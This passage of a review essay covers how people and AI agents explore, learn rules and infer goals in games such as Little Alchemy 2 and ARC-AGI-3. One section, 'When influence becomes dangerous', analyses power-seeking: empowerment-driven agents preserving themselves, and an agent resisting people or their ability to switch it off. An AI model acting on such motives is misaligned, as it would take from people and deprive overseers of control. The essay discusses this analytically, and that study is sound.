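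People who had higher empowerment or had visited a greater variety of states unlocked more achievements. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that explorers gain most from seeing new things early on, and later from learning to control them.

The link between empowerment and success is weaker evidence that people *seek* influence than it may appear. The researchers summed empowerment over every situation a player had experienced and treated untried actions as offering almost none, so a player who got further would accumulate more of it whatever their motive. Information gain was not linked to success in the same way, but that may also be due to how the researchers measured it. They counted how often a player had tried each action in each situation, so someone who pressed a useless key in a new place scored as having learned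 something.

### Influence in Little Alchemy 2

The best evidence that people pursue influence comes from the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players are not paid or given a target. They begin with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to try to make a new one. For example, fire and earth make lava, and lava and sea make primordial soup. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, or about one in 75.

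*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players. It defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help make, a simpler measure than the formula above. For example, a human, made from clay and life, leads to 83 further elements, while an alien, made from space and life, leads only to a UFO.

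They compared this with a strategy that favours elements the player has rarely used. It gives each element the value

$$U_e=\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e+1}},$$

where $T$ is the number of attempts so far and $t_e$ the number that used element $e$. After 100 attempts, an element the player has never used has a value of about 2.1, and one they have used eight times has a value of 0.7. This strategy spreads attempts evenly but doesn't distinguish a human from an alien.

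People were more likely to use a new element immediately if it was an empowering one, while simulated random players showed no such preference. People were also more likely to keep playing after making empowering elements. Recent success in itself made them more likely to stop, perhaps because people like to finish after doing well. Overall, a mixture of the two strategies described their choices best.

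In a follow-up experiment, the researchers removed the recognisable meanings of the elements, and players no longer preferred the empowering ones. People had evidently been using what they knew about the world to guess which elements would be useful. Someone who has never played can guess that a human will combine with more things than an alien will. Dubey and colleagues found the same dependence on priors when they redrew their platform game. A poor explorer may therefore simply lack the knowledge to tell which options are promising.

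Brändle and colleagues interpret the preference as an intrinsic motivation, a wish for influence for its own sake. The data also fit the explanation that players simply want to make as many elements as possible, since an element that leads to 83 others helps them do that. The decision to keep playing fits this explanation too, because a player with a promising new element can expect more successes soon. The study shows that people pursue influence in this game, but not whether they value it in itself or as an instrumental goal.

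### Language models at the same game

In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had five language models play Little Alchemy 2. Each model received the rules, its current elements and a record of earlier attempts, and made 500 attempts per run. They repeated each run five times, and for every model except o1 they did this at four settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is.

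| Player | Elements discovered, on average |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

The two models that beat people, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were the two trained to reason at length before answering. But the human figure is difficult to compare with the others because it covers each person's first 500 attempts, and 90% of people stopped before reaching 500. The average player made only 158 attempts in total and found 51 elements, about one for every three attempts, while GPT-4o found one for every 14. This comparison favors people somewhat, since new elements become harder to find as the game goes on, but the table still understates how far the weaker models trailed and exaggerates the lead of o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Those two models may also have memorized some of the game's combinations, since players have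 published lists of them online.

Most models gave almost no weight to empowerment when choosing elements, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, led models to try less-used elements more often and moderately improved their results. It had no significant effect on how much they favoured empowering elements.

To find out why, the researchers examined LLaMA 3.1 70B, which processes its input through 80 layers in sequence. A signal in layer 2 tracked how little the model had used an element, but a signal tracking empowerment appeared only in layer 72. The signal that best predicted the model's choices was in layer 1. The researchers conclude that the model "thinks too fast", choosing before it has computed which elements are empowering.

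This conclusion goes further than the evidence. A signal in an early layer can predict a choice without determining it, because later layers also contribute to the output. When the researchers disabled the empowerment signal, which appears in later layers, the model favoured empowering elements less, so that signal must have been influencing its choices. The comparison between models is more persuasive. DeepSeek-R1 spent much longer than GPT-4o predicting outcomes and reviewing past attempts, and it found more than twice as many elements. Pan and colleagues also tried easier remedies, changing GPT-4o's instructions and adjusting the weaker models' internal signals, but these brought no significant improvement.

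All five models are now obsolete, and newer systems can benefit from choosing their own experiments. *ExplorationBench* (2026) tests AI systems in invented worlds where remembered facts are of little use. In one of these, AlienCode, no run scored above 15.7% before exploring. After designing their own experiments, the ten systems reached a median of 67.4%. When they all received the same fixed series of experiments instead, the median was 5.7%.

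In a third condition, each system received the experiments from the best of its own three earlier runs. The median was 41.2%, and nine of the ten systems did worse than when they chose experiments as they went along, even though the experiments they received were good. Apparently an experiment is most useful to a system that has just thought of a reason to run it. In another set of tasks, which involved trying out proofs, it mattered which proofs the systems tried but not whether they had chosen them.

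### Searching without understanding

An agent can also make progress in an unfamiliar game without figuring out how the game works. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize held a competition on three hidden preview games and ranked the entries by how many levels they completed. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen. In the game vc33, it began with nearly 350 clicks that did nothing, then learned which parts of the screen responded and clicked mostly on those. This is a crude search for influence, since an action that never changes anything can't contribute to empowerment.

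The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the screens it had seen and the actions that led from one to another. It dropped actions that changed nothing or led in circles. Whenever it completed a level, it worked backwards through the map to label each screen with its distance from completion, then trained a network to prefer actions that reduced that distance.

| Entry | Method | Levels | Actions | Actions per level | Score |
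|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Predicts which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 14,220 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Maps screens, learns which lead to success | 13 | 109,108 | 8,393 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Maps screens, tries everything | 12 | 278,158 | 23,180 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes programs | 5 | 11,890 | 2,378 | 8.04% |

The searchers completed the most levels but needed thousands of actions for each, whereas people usually finished an entire preview game within a few hundred. Fluxonian, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored higher than Blind Squirrel despite completing far fewer levels, because the score rewarded efficiency. But with the same allowance of 4,000 actions per game, a player that pressed keys at random completed six levels of the hidden games and Fluxonian completed five, so Fluxonian's higher score doesn't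 mean it understood the games.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* describes the agent in the table's third entry. The agent does not learn in the usual sense. It divides the screen into patches of a single colour, ignores whatever looks like a status bar, and sorts the patches into five groups by how much they look like buttons. On any screen, it tries an untested action from the most promising group. If none is left, it takes the shortest known route to a screen that has one, and when it has exhausted the group on every known screen, it moves on to the next group. In the competition, a bug sometimes caused it to reset the game repeatedly because the agent had not marked the reset as already tried. The corrected version completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six preview games.

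This resembles the children's systematic search, but the agent treats every new screen as a new place. A child who finds socks in three identical drawers will probably expect socks in the fourth. In ls20, a single spot on the map can correspond to 96 different screens, one for each form of the key, and the agent has to test its moves again on each. A person who understands what the turning tile does needs to step on it only a few times. The agent coped with the first two levels but struggled from the third, where colour is introduced and the number of screens becomes too large.

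ARC Prize concluded that some preview games had been "too friendly to random search", and it made the final benchmark much stricter. People finish the first level of vc33 in fewer than about five actions. The current rule stops an agent at five times the human count, so StochasticGoose would probably have run out of moves within its first 25 clicks, long before it learned what to click. Its success in 2025 and the failure of frontier models in March 2026 therefore don't show that a small network explored better than they did, because the network could make hundreds of thousands of mistakes.

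### Do the public games need exploration at all?

Liew (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *Explore Before You Solve* that the final benchmark's public games are still too easy to beat by brute force, and claims that "non-intelligent strategies" can win all 25. By Liew's count, a single blind action wins ten games, and one action after a probe wins five more. Repeating the same action 50 to 200 times wins eight, repeatedly pressing a direction key wins one, and a varied sequence of moves wins the last. If this were true, a high score on the public games would be almost no evidence of exploration.

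Most of these wins are probably not real, because no single action could win a game with six or more levels. Liew also reports that in 18 of the 25 games, a program that clicks without specifying a location crashes the game, and the benchmark's software records a win. Liew distinguishes these false wins from those of the agent in the paper, a small language model that probes a game before planning. But in ft09, the one game this agent won every time, the software logged an error immediately before the win in all four runs that Liew examined. The paper acknowledges that the cause is unconfirmed.

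The scores also give reason to doubt these wins. The agent "solved" four games and scored 0.2116, which is exactly $4\times1.15^2/25$. Each of those games therefore counted as a complete and extremely efficient win, even though the agent may not have finished any level. If a single ordinary action could win ten games, a random player should have won several of them by accident, but Liew's own random player made 200 moves in each game and won none.

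The repeated-action wins are just as doubtful. According to Liew, 129 presses of one direction key win ls20, but it is hard to see how one key could take a player over the right tiles and to the goal on seven different maps. The human baselines for the eight games in this group total between 350 and 1,843 actions per game, far more than the 50 to 200 that are supposedly enough. In some of these runs, the player may have run out of lives, and the program may have counted the end of the game as a win.

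The designers' checks could miss levels that a player can beat by pressing one key over and over. They tested the levels with random play, but a random player almost never presses the same key a hundred times in a row. They also mapped the states a player could reach, which should expose such shortcuts, but the maps of larger levels are incomplete.

Liew is nevertheless right that scores on the public games are poor evidence of exploration. *ARC-AGI-3* makes the same point, and the benchmark's designers released a program that scores 100% on all of these games by replaying human moves. The private games are a better test because outsiders can't record solutions in advance. Liew entered a search program in the competition that uses the private games and reports a score of 30%. Liew's paper describes this in one place as a result on all 55 games and in another as a leaderboard score on only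 some of them, so it doesn't establish how well search works on the private games.

### When influence becomes dangerous

Good explorers look for ways to influence their environment. In ls20, for example, a player might detour to collect pellets that give extra moves for later. This is ordinary competent play, but it also counts as power-seeking under the definition in the background section.

Some programs pursue only empowerment, a measure of their influence over their surroundings. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) notes that maximising empowerment can lead an agent to preserve itself and keep its options open, even if nobody has given it a goal. In a simulation similar to Minecraft, one such agent rebuilt its surroundings to stay alive. It needed no separate drive to survive, because a dead agent has no influence and therefore zero empowerment. People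 who argue that advanced AI would seek power predict similar behaviour on a far larger scale, and some base their arguments on theorems about keeping options open. Yet researchers have mostly regarded the behaviour as useful. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) recommends empowerment as one of several motives for robots and for more natural characters in games.

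Whether an agent wants influence for its own sake affects how it acts. In the earlier example of the closet with £10 in it, an agent that wants the money will leave the landing and give up its options, while one that wants only influence will stay where it is. Winning a game often requires the same sacrifice, since a player has to commit to one route and use up limited moves. An agent that plays well must therefore be willing to give up influence as well as gather it. That is mildly reassuring, but an agent with a very demanding goal could gather influence for a long time before it had enough.

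The behaviour would become dangerous only if the agent's influence extended beyond the game, to things such as money, computers or other people's decisions. The agent would also have to keep pursuing its aim from one task to the next, whereas a player's interest in pellets ends with the level. Even then, much influence is harmless. A player who makes a human in Little Alchemy 2, for example, takes nothing from anyone else. But an agent would have a reason to resist people if it could gain options only by taking something from them, or if their ability to switch it off limited what it could do. To be dangerous, it would also have to be capable enough to succeed.

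## Turning observations into rules

The observations a player makes while exploring a game are of little use on the next level until the player turns them into rules. A set of such rules is a *world model*, an internal representation that the player can use to predict what will follow from an action. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins et al., 2025) includes an environment's objects, rules and causal relations in this model. A player can use it to test a plan mentally before making any moves. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

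### One tile in ls20

Researchers break a game's rules down into *mechanics*, each of which has a condition and an effect. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, describe a mechanic $m$ by a condition $C_m$ and an effect $E_m$. In simplified notation,

$$\text{if } C_m(s,a) \text{ holds, then } v_m \leftarrow E_m(s,a),$$

where the player takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $v_m$ stands for whatever part of the game the mechanic changes. They catalogued 354 mechanics in the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, or about 14 per game. In bp35, for example, clicking a green support removes it.

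In ls20, the turning tile's condition is that the player's shape moves onto it, and its effect is that the key in the corner makes a quarter turn. A new player sees only that they pressed up, the shape landed on an odd-looking tile, and a figure in the corner rotated. Several rules fit this single event. The tile may turn the figure every time or only once, pressing up may turn it, or the figure may turn by itself every fifth move.

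Two more moves are enough to separate these rules, as long as neither is a fifth move. The player presses up again, moving the shape onto plain floor, and the figure stays still. Then they press down to return to the tile, and the figure turns again. The table shows how much each observation should shift the player's beliefs if the four rules start equally likely and the player allows a 1% chance of having misread the screen.

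| Candidate rule | After the first event | After moving up on plain floor | After returning to the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tile turns the figure every time | 25% | 33.2% | 98% |
| Pressing up turns the figure | 25% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| The tile works only once | 25% | 33.2% | 1% |
| The figure turns on every fifth move | 25% | 33.2% | 1% |

The player can now use the rule to plan. If the key is three quarter-turns away from the figure at the goal, they must step onto the tile three times, stepping off in between, and keep enough moves to reach the goal. The rule is about a kind of tile, not a place on the map, so it still works when the next level moves the tile. A player who remembers only that the figure changed "when I went up there" has to start again on the new level.

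### A program that learns games as theories

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built a program that learns rules in much this way. They call the approach *theory-based reinforcement learning* and the program EMPA, for Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent.

EMPA's theories are short game descriptions in an existing language for simple video games. Each lists the kinds of object, how they move, what happens when two kinds touch, and what ends the game. In the game Bait, for instance, a box moves when the player pushes it, a box that touches a hole fills it, and a player who touches a hole dies. With ten kinds of object, there are more than $3.6\times10^{37}$ possible descriptions.

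The program scores a description $\theta$ by Bayes' rule,

$$p(\theta\mid s,a)\ \propto\ p(s\mid\theta,a)\,p(\theta),$$

where $s$ is the sequence of states it has seen and $a$ the actions it took. All descriptions start out equally likely, so the evidence decides between them. A set of interaction rules does well at a given moment if it explains every event and if every event it predicts occurs. Otherwise its probability drops sharply, as in the table above. EMPA can't check $10^{37}$ descriptions one by one, so it learns about movement, contact and endings separately and keeps only the best current rule for each contact. When a rule fails, it adds the smallest condition that would explain the failure. If a door that used to block the player now opens, perhaps the player needed a key.

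EMPA then looks for the events it can learn most from. It assumes that all objects of a kind behave alike, so it can learn nearly everything about how two kinds interact from one collision between them. It therefore plans routes just to bring together two kinds that it has never seen touch. When the player picks something up, EMPA tests the player's contacts with other objects again, because the new item may change the results. It also tries to remove every object of a kind, in case that ends the game.

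EMPA plans by using its most probable description as a simulator and searching through simulated moves. It gives the most value to states that win the game or complete a test, and less to states that bring it closer to either. It plans again if its position differs from the prediction or a nearby dangerous object has moved unexpectedly.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with twenty people playing each game. Everyone saw plain coloured blocks, and the instructions explained only the keys and told people to figure out how each game worked. The researchers measured learning efficiency as

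$$\kappa=\frac{w}{L}\cdot\frac{w}{t},$$

where the player wins $w$ of the game's $L$ levels in $t$ steps.

EMPA won all five levels of the game Bait in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. DDQN, a well-known reinforcement learner that builds no model of the game, needed 250,000 steps to win the first two levels and never won the third, even after a million. EMPA's score is roughly 0.005, about 1,600 times DDQN's score of roughly 0.0000032 at 250,000 steps.

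EMPA was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79 of the 90. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow, a newer learner, did no better than DDQN on average.

Tsividis and colleagues use the gap between EMPA and DDQN to estimate how much human-like knowledge helps. As they point out, the gap is weak evidence of which learns better from scratch, since DDQN starts with almost no knowledge and is still acting mostly at random when people have already finished. Their tests of EMPA with parts removed are more informative. When they replaced its planned experiments with random actions, it failed badly at games where a player must do several things in order before seeing how to win. Learning rules quickly was not enough if the program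 never reached the events it needed to learn from.

EMPA also had a lot of help. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to perceive them. The researchers told it which object it controlled and which were walls, and all 90 games are written in the same description language as its theories. Those theories cannot describe the turning tile in ls20, because their rules can only change objects that touch. The results therefore show that an agent can learn fast when it starts with the right kinds of rule, but not where a more general agent would get them.

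### Testing the model without relying on the score

A game score measures an agent's world model only indirectly, because it also depends on luck and planning. Ying and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how agents learn as well. They propose limiting the number of attempts, comparing how agents explore, and examining what agents believe about the rules. They also observe that a game stops being novel once players know it, so a lasting test needs a steady supply of new games.

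*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents *AutumnBench*, which measures learning separately from winning. A player explores each of its 43 small grid worlds freely, with no score, for as long as they like. In the test that follows, the player must either choose the correct picture of a hidden part of the screen, notice when one of the rules changes, or bring part of the grid into a given arrangement. Someone who understands their kitchen can similarly judge when a covered pot is done or notice that the knives have moved.

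The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better on all three kinds of test, but the true gap must be smaller than the published one, because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts. The researchers chose that percentile to represent an engaged person. On a pass-or-fail problem, it gives people full marks if about a quarter of them pass. The picture test has six options, so 20 people guessing at random would earn full marks on roughly a quarter of those problems.

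Players could reset a world to its starting state whenever they wanted. People did so regularly, and they tended to repeat similar actions before and after a reset, as an experimenter does when changing one thing at a time. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. Warrier and colleagues suspect that people used resets to test hypotheses, though they acknowledge that their data can't show whether resetting caused the better scores. The models also tended to keep the rules they had learned even after noticing that the test contradicted them.

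A test from November 2026 measures rule learning still more directly, by removing the player's choices. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) showed a small neural network recordings of people playing 20 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The network had to predict each next frame before learning from it. Copying the previous frame gets 98.8% of the cells right, because most of the screen never changes. The researchers therefore scored only the cells that each mechanic altered, and counted how often the network had already seen that mechanic. They left out the winning conditions, since each takes effect only once per level.

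The network had trained on other games and kept learning during play. It reached an average accuracy of 70% on half of the 69 mechanics within 36 exposures, and on 62% of them within 100. No other system reached that accuracy on even half as many mechanics within 100 exposures, including a general language model that received the whole history as text. The network mastered few mechanics with its learning switched off, so its training on other games was not enough. People haven't taken this test, but a person who needed 36 visits to the turning tile would run out of moves in ls20. Even so, adding the network's predictions to a program that explores by mapping screens tripled the program's ARC-AGI-3 score, although its way of exploring stayed the same.

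### Where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went wrong

In spring 2026, frontier models could describe events in these games fairly well but still lost. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published that May, examines 160 replays together with the models' accounts of their reasoning.

The most common problem was that a model noticed a local effect but didn't turn it into a rule it could use. In the game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. By its fourth step, Opus had worked out which key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never combined the two, because it didn't see that the container's position determines where the paint goes, and it scored zero on the game. Opus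 also didn't recognize that the pattern was a target, so this was partly a failure to infer the goal.

Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a falling-sand simulation or as the colour-filling puzzle Flood-It, and it treated ls20 as Breakout, a game about bouncing a ball off a paddle. Elsewhere the models brought up Tetris, Frogger, Pong and others, and used their moves to test features of those games that the new ones lack.

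But people also compare new games with things outside them. Liu and colleagues recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played, and found such comparisons in 26% of 144 successful plays. One person playing bp35 thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and gave up the idea. AI agents made comparisons in 22% of their successful plays, and one agent correctly related a game to peg solitaire. So analogies can help as long as the player drops them when they fail.

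ka59 shows how a win can reinforce a mistake. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), its opening screen contains two rings, each around an empty space that would fit a movable square. The game also has a second character that the player can switch to. Opus believed that clicking teleported the character it was already controlling. This was wrong, but the first level was forgiving enough that Opus won it in 37 actions anyway. The second level required pushing and matching shapes. Opus responded by simplifying its theory to "click each target to fill it" and never recovered. GPT-5.5 described the two targets and the second character correctly in the same game, but didn't act on that description.

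According to ARC Prize, Opus generally settled on a theory quickly and acted on it even when it was wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 came up with more theories, including some right ones, but kept switching between them. In the game ar25, where movements are mirrored, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring but then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

This contrast is less secure than the individual cases. GPT-5.5's official score comes from the normal test, which didn't show its reasoning, so the staff ran it again in a special mode that prompted it to describe how it interpreted each game. That prompt could easily make a model list more interpretations than it otherwise would.

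The staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand, but they don't report how often the tools were wrong or how many replays showed each problem. A false belief in a losing game also may not have caused the loss. Liu and colleagues counted 593 false conclusions about mechanics in 119 *successful* plays by AI agents, or about five per play. The agents later corrected 76% of them, and people corrected 11 of the 15 false conclusions they voiced. So misunderstanding clicking probably hurt Opus in ka59 less than keeping that belief after the second level had contradicted it.

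### GPT-6 Astra's notes and tools

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had largely overcome these problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote notes in its own compact notation. In the game s5i5, where the player adjusts the lengths of coloured parts, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, so this is a plan of three changes in order. A note from another game gives the turn and the player's position, and records that the player is carrying nothing and facing west. Astra's notes connect objects, rules and the order of moves, whereas Opus had known what two keys did in cd82 without connecting them.

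The agents' notes are more exact than most people's understanding. Liu and colleagues found that half of the successful human plays included a rough description of a mechanic, compared with only 14% of the successful AI plays. For example, a person might say that an enemy follows the player's path but not how far behind. One agent instead recorded an enemy's patrol as five row coordinates with a fixed period. Evidently a rough model is often enough to win, and people seem not to bother working out a better one.

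In *PRO-LONG* (2026), a harness that gives a coding agent a log of the game so far, Astra could also run code, and it wrote programs that did much of what EMPA does. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions with what happened. Tsividis and colleagues had given EMPA a language for its rules, while Astra devised a suitable representation for each game.

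Much smaller models can also work this way. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first mid-competition prize to a system from Tufa Labs in which an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, investigates each game by writing and running Python. The team found that the model played better when it improvised than when it used tools they had built by hand.

Astra's best setup, which preserved the model's private reasoning, raised its score from 62.7% to nearly 100%. In that setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. It now says that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics.

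This result shows that Astra needs very little experience of a game to learn its rules, at least when the rules are fixed and the game has a definite end, as in ARC-AGI-3. It is less clear evidence that Astra thinks better than people. The participants earned nothing extra for saving moves, so they had little reason to stop and think before pressing a key, while Astra could reason at length between actions. Astra's notes may not explain its efficiency either, because the two findings seem to come from different setups. Astra used notes to carry information forward in the standard harness, while the 96% figure comes from the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning.

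### Must a capable agent have a world model?

Astra wrote down much of what it knew, so observers could see that it had a model of each game. Other agents may write nothing, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions an agent must have learned a world model, and that observers can infer this model from the agent's choices.

The theorem assumes that the environment has fixed rules and finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal can be to reach certain states or take certain actions, immediately or eventually. It can also combine several of these in sequence or offer alternatives. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible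 chance, so $\delta$ limits how far the agent can fall short.

Let $P$ be the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The theorem states that anyone who can watch how the agent acts when given different goals can work out an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The estimate is off by at most 0.07 when the true probability is 0.7, the depth is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1. The error shrinks as the agent masters longer goals.

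The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and an observer who doesn't know this tells the agent to pull it ten times. At the start, the agent must commit to the door opening either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and it succeeds if the result matches its choice.

| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ | A perfect agent picks |
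|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most 8 |

Because the agent changes its choice between $r = 6$ and $r = 7$, the observer can conclude that the door opens on roughly 64% to 74% of pulls. With 100 pulls, the range narrows to about one percentage point. An agent that had learned nothing about the lever couldn't choose well for every $r$. The observer recovers all of the environment's rules by repeating the test for every state and action.

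The result doesn't extend to agents that only need to get the next step right. Such an agent can pick the action most likely to work without knowing how likely that is, and Richens and colleagues prove that one can't learn anything useful about the probabilities from its choices. The method seems fairly robust for agents that pursue longer goals. In a simulated environment with 20 states, it recovered accurate models on average even from agents that failed completely at some goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses agents that see only part of their environment.

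Winning an ARC-AGI-3 game isn't enough to prove that a model has a complete world model of the game. The theorem requires competence at many different goals, and winning is only one. In ls20, the others would include losing every life on purpose and finishing a level with as few moves left as possible. The theorem is also about agents that are already competent in an environment, so it doesn't cover how quickly they could learn a new one.

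The theorem also doesn't show that such an agent has goals of its own. Formally, the agent is a function that takes a history and a goal and returns an action, and the observer supplies the goal. An agent that does nothing until someone gives it an instruction can satisfy every assumption. A taxi driver who can reach any address must know the city, but a passenger can't infer from this where the driver would like to go, or whether the driver wants to go anywhere. Richens and colleagues add that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

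The theorem is instead relevant to capability. They point out that an accurate world model is enough in principle to work out a good plan for any well-defined objective in that environment, without further experience. A capable agent that developed a harmful goal might therefore already know much of what it needed to pursue it. People could also extract the agent's world model to help supervise it, using the model to check what a proposed plan would do.

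## Working out what counts as winning

A player could predict what every tile in ls20 will do and still not know what to aim for. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the missing ability "goal-setting", a term that covers three different abilities.

Suppose a girl at a playground watches other children running about and works out that they are trying to reach a tree without being touched. This is *goal inference*. Her brother tells her to join in, and she starts trying to reach the tree. This is *goal adoption*, taking on a goal that someone else has supplied. Later she gets bored and tries to hop around the tree with her eyes closed. This is *goal generation*, because nobody suggested it.

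These abilities can occur separately. A parent on a bench may understand the game perfectly but not want to play, while a child who is told to "touch the tree" can adopt that goal without having to infer it.

### What the games ask for

ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests whether a player can infer the goal. The designers chose one winning condition for each game, and a level ends only when the player meets it. A player also has to adopt the goal of winning, but every model gets the same instruction, so the benchmark can't show how a model would respond to a different instruction. Researchers could test this by asking the same model first to win a game and then to lose all its lives as fast as possible.

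Even people didn't always adopt the intended goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a few participants abandoned hard games to try a larger number of easy ones, apparently because they had misunderstood the $5 payment for each success. But they may have understood the payment and tried to collect it as often as possible.

According to the paper, an agent must decide what to target "based on its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". Suppose an agent playing ls20 had its own drive to see the key in all 96 of its forms. It would need to explore, learn the rules and plan a route, but it would still score zero if it never went to the goal. An agent that wanted only to win, as instructed, would lose no points for lacking other desires. An agent therefore earns no credit for generating its own goals, and can lose points by doing so.

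A player has to take an interest in a strange tile before knowing that it matters, and the wish to win is reason enough to investigate it. That early interest therefore doesn't justify the phrase. The player sets many intermediate goals without instruction, but all of them can serve the goal in the prompt.

ARC Prize dropped the reference to drive in its September report on GPT-6 Astra. It now describes goal-setting as identifying "target future states with only sparse rewards", which fits the games better. The rewards are sparse because a player gets little sign of success until a level ends. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games have "closed-ended mechanics and goals". Astra's score of 99.9% in the provider adapter shows that it can infer winning conditions of this kind, but it doesn't show whether Astra would ever set itself a goal.

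### How infants read goals

People begin to infer goals in their first year. In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward published an experiment in which infants repeatedly saw a hand reach for one of two toys. She then swapped the toys. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, reports that the infants looked longer when the hand went to the old place for the other toy than when it went to the new place for the original toy. They seem to have expected the hand to go for the same toy as before. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead. Infants also don't seem to need practice at an action to infer its goal, since *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) extends the finding to kinds of reaching that they can't yet do.

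Csibra points out that the infants connected the hand with a particular toy but may not have understood that the hand reached *in order to* get it. Someone who understands that would not expect the action when it isn't needed, just as nobody expects a person to uncork an empty bottle.

György Gergely, Csibra and colleagues had tested this in two studies, published in 1995 and 1999. They showed infants an animation of a ball jumping over a barrier to reach another ball. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier, and the ball either jumped as before or rolled straight across. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times. Other infants had first seen the barrier standing behind the ball, where it blocked nothing, so the jump had never served a purpose. These infants did not look longer at the later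 jump than at the straight path.

Csibra describes this reasoning as a relation between an action, its surroundings and its end state. If infants assume that the action is efficient, they can work out any one of these from the other two. In a further experiment, twelve-month-olds saw a large ball chase a small one off the screen but never saw it catch the small ball. When the researchers revealed the rest of the scene and the small ball stopped, the infants looked longer if the large ball went past it than if it stopped alongside. They had inferred a goal they had never seen achieved. Csibra adds that infants could do this without any idea of desires or beliefs.

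A new player of ls20 also has to infer an end state that they have never seen. They have no other player to watch, but they can reason in a similar way about the surroundings. The game includes a tile that turns a figure, which suggests that the figure's orientation matters, and the map shows a second figure for comparison. This reasoning works because somebody designed the game to be won, and it would work poorly in surroundings that nobody designed.

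Effort is a clue to how much an agent wants something. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) found that ten-month-olds expect an agent to prefer the goal it has worked harder to reach. Similarly, if a neighbour cycles through the rain to choir practice but skips yoga when it drizzles, an adult might conclude that the neighbour prefers singing.

### Goals, efficiency and probability

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, turn this kind of reasoning into a calculation. They assume that an agent in state $s$ with a given goal chooses action $a$ with probability

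$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a')\big)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent begins with $a$, and $\beta$ is the agent's efficiency. When $\beta$ is zero the agent moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always taking the lowest-cost path.

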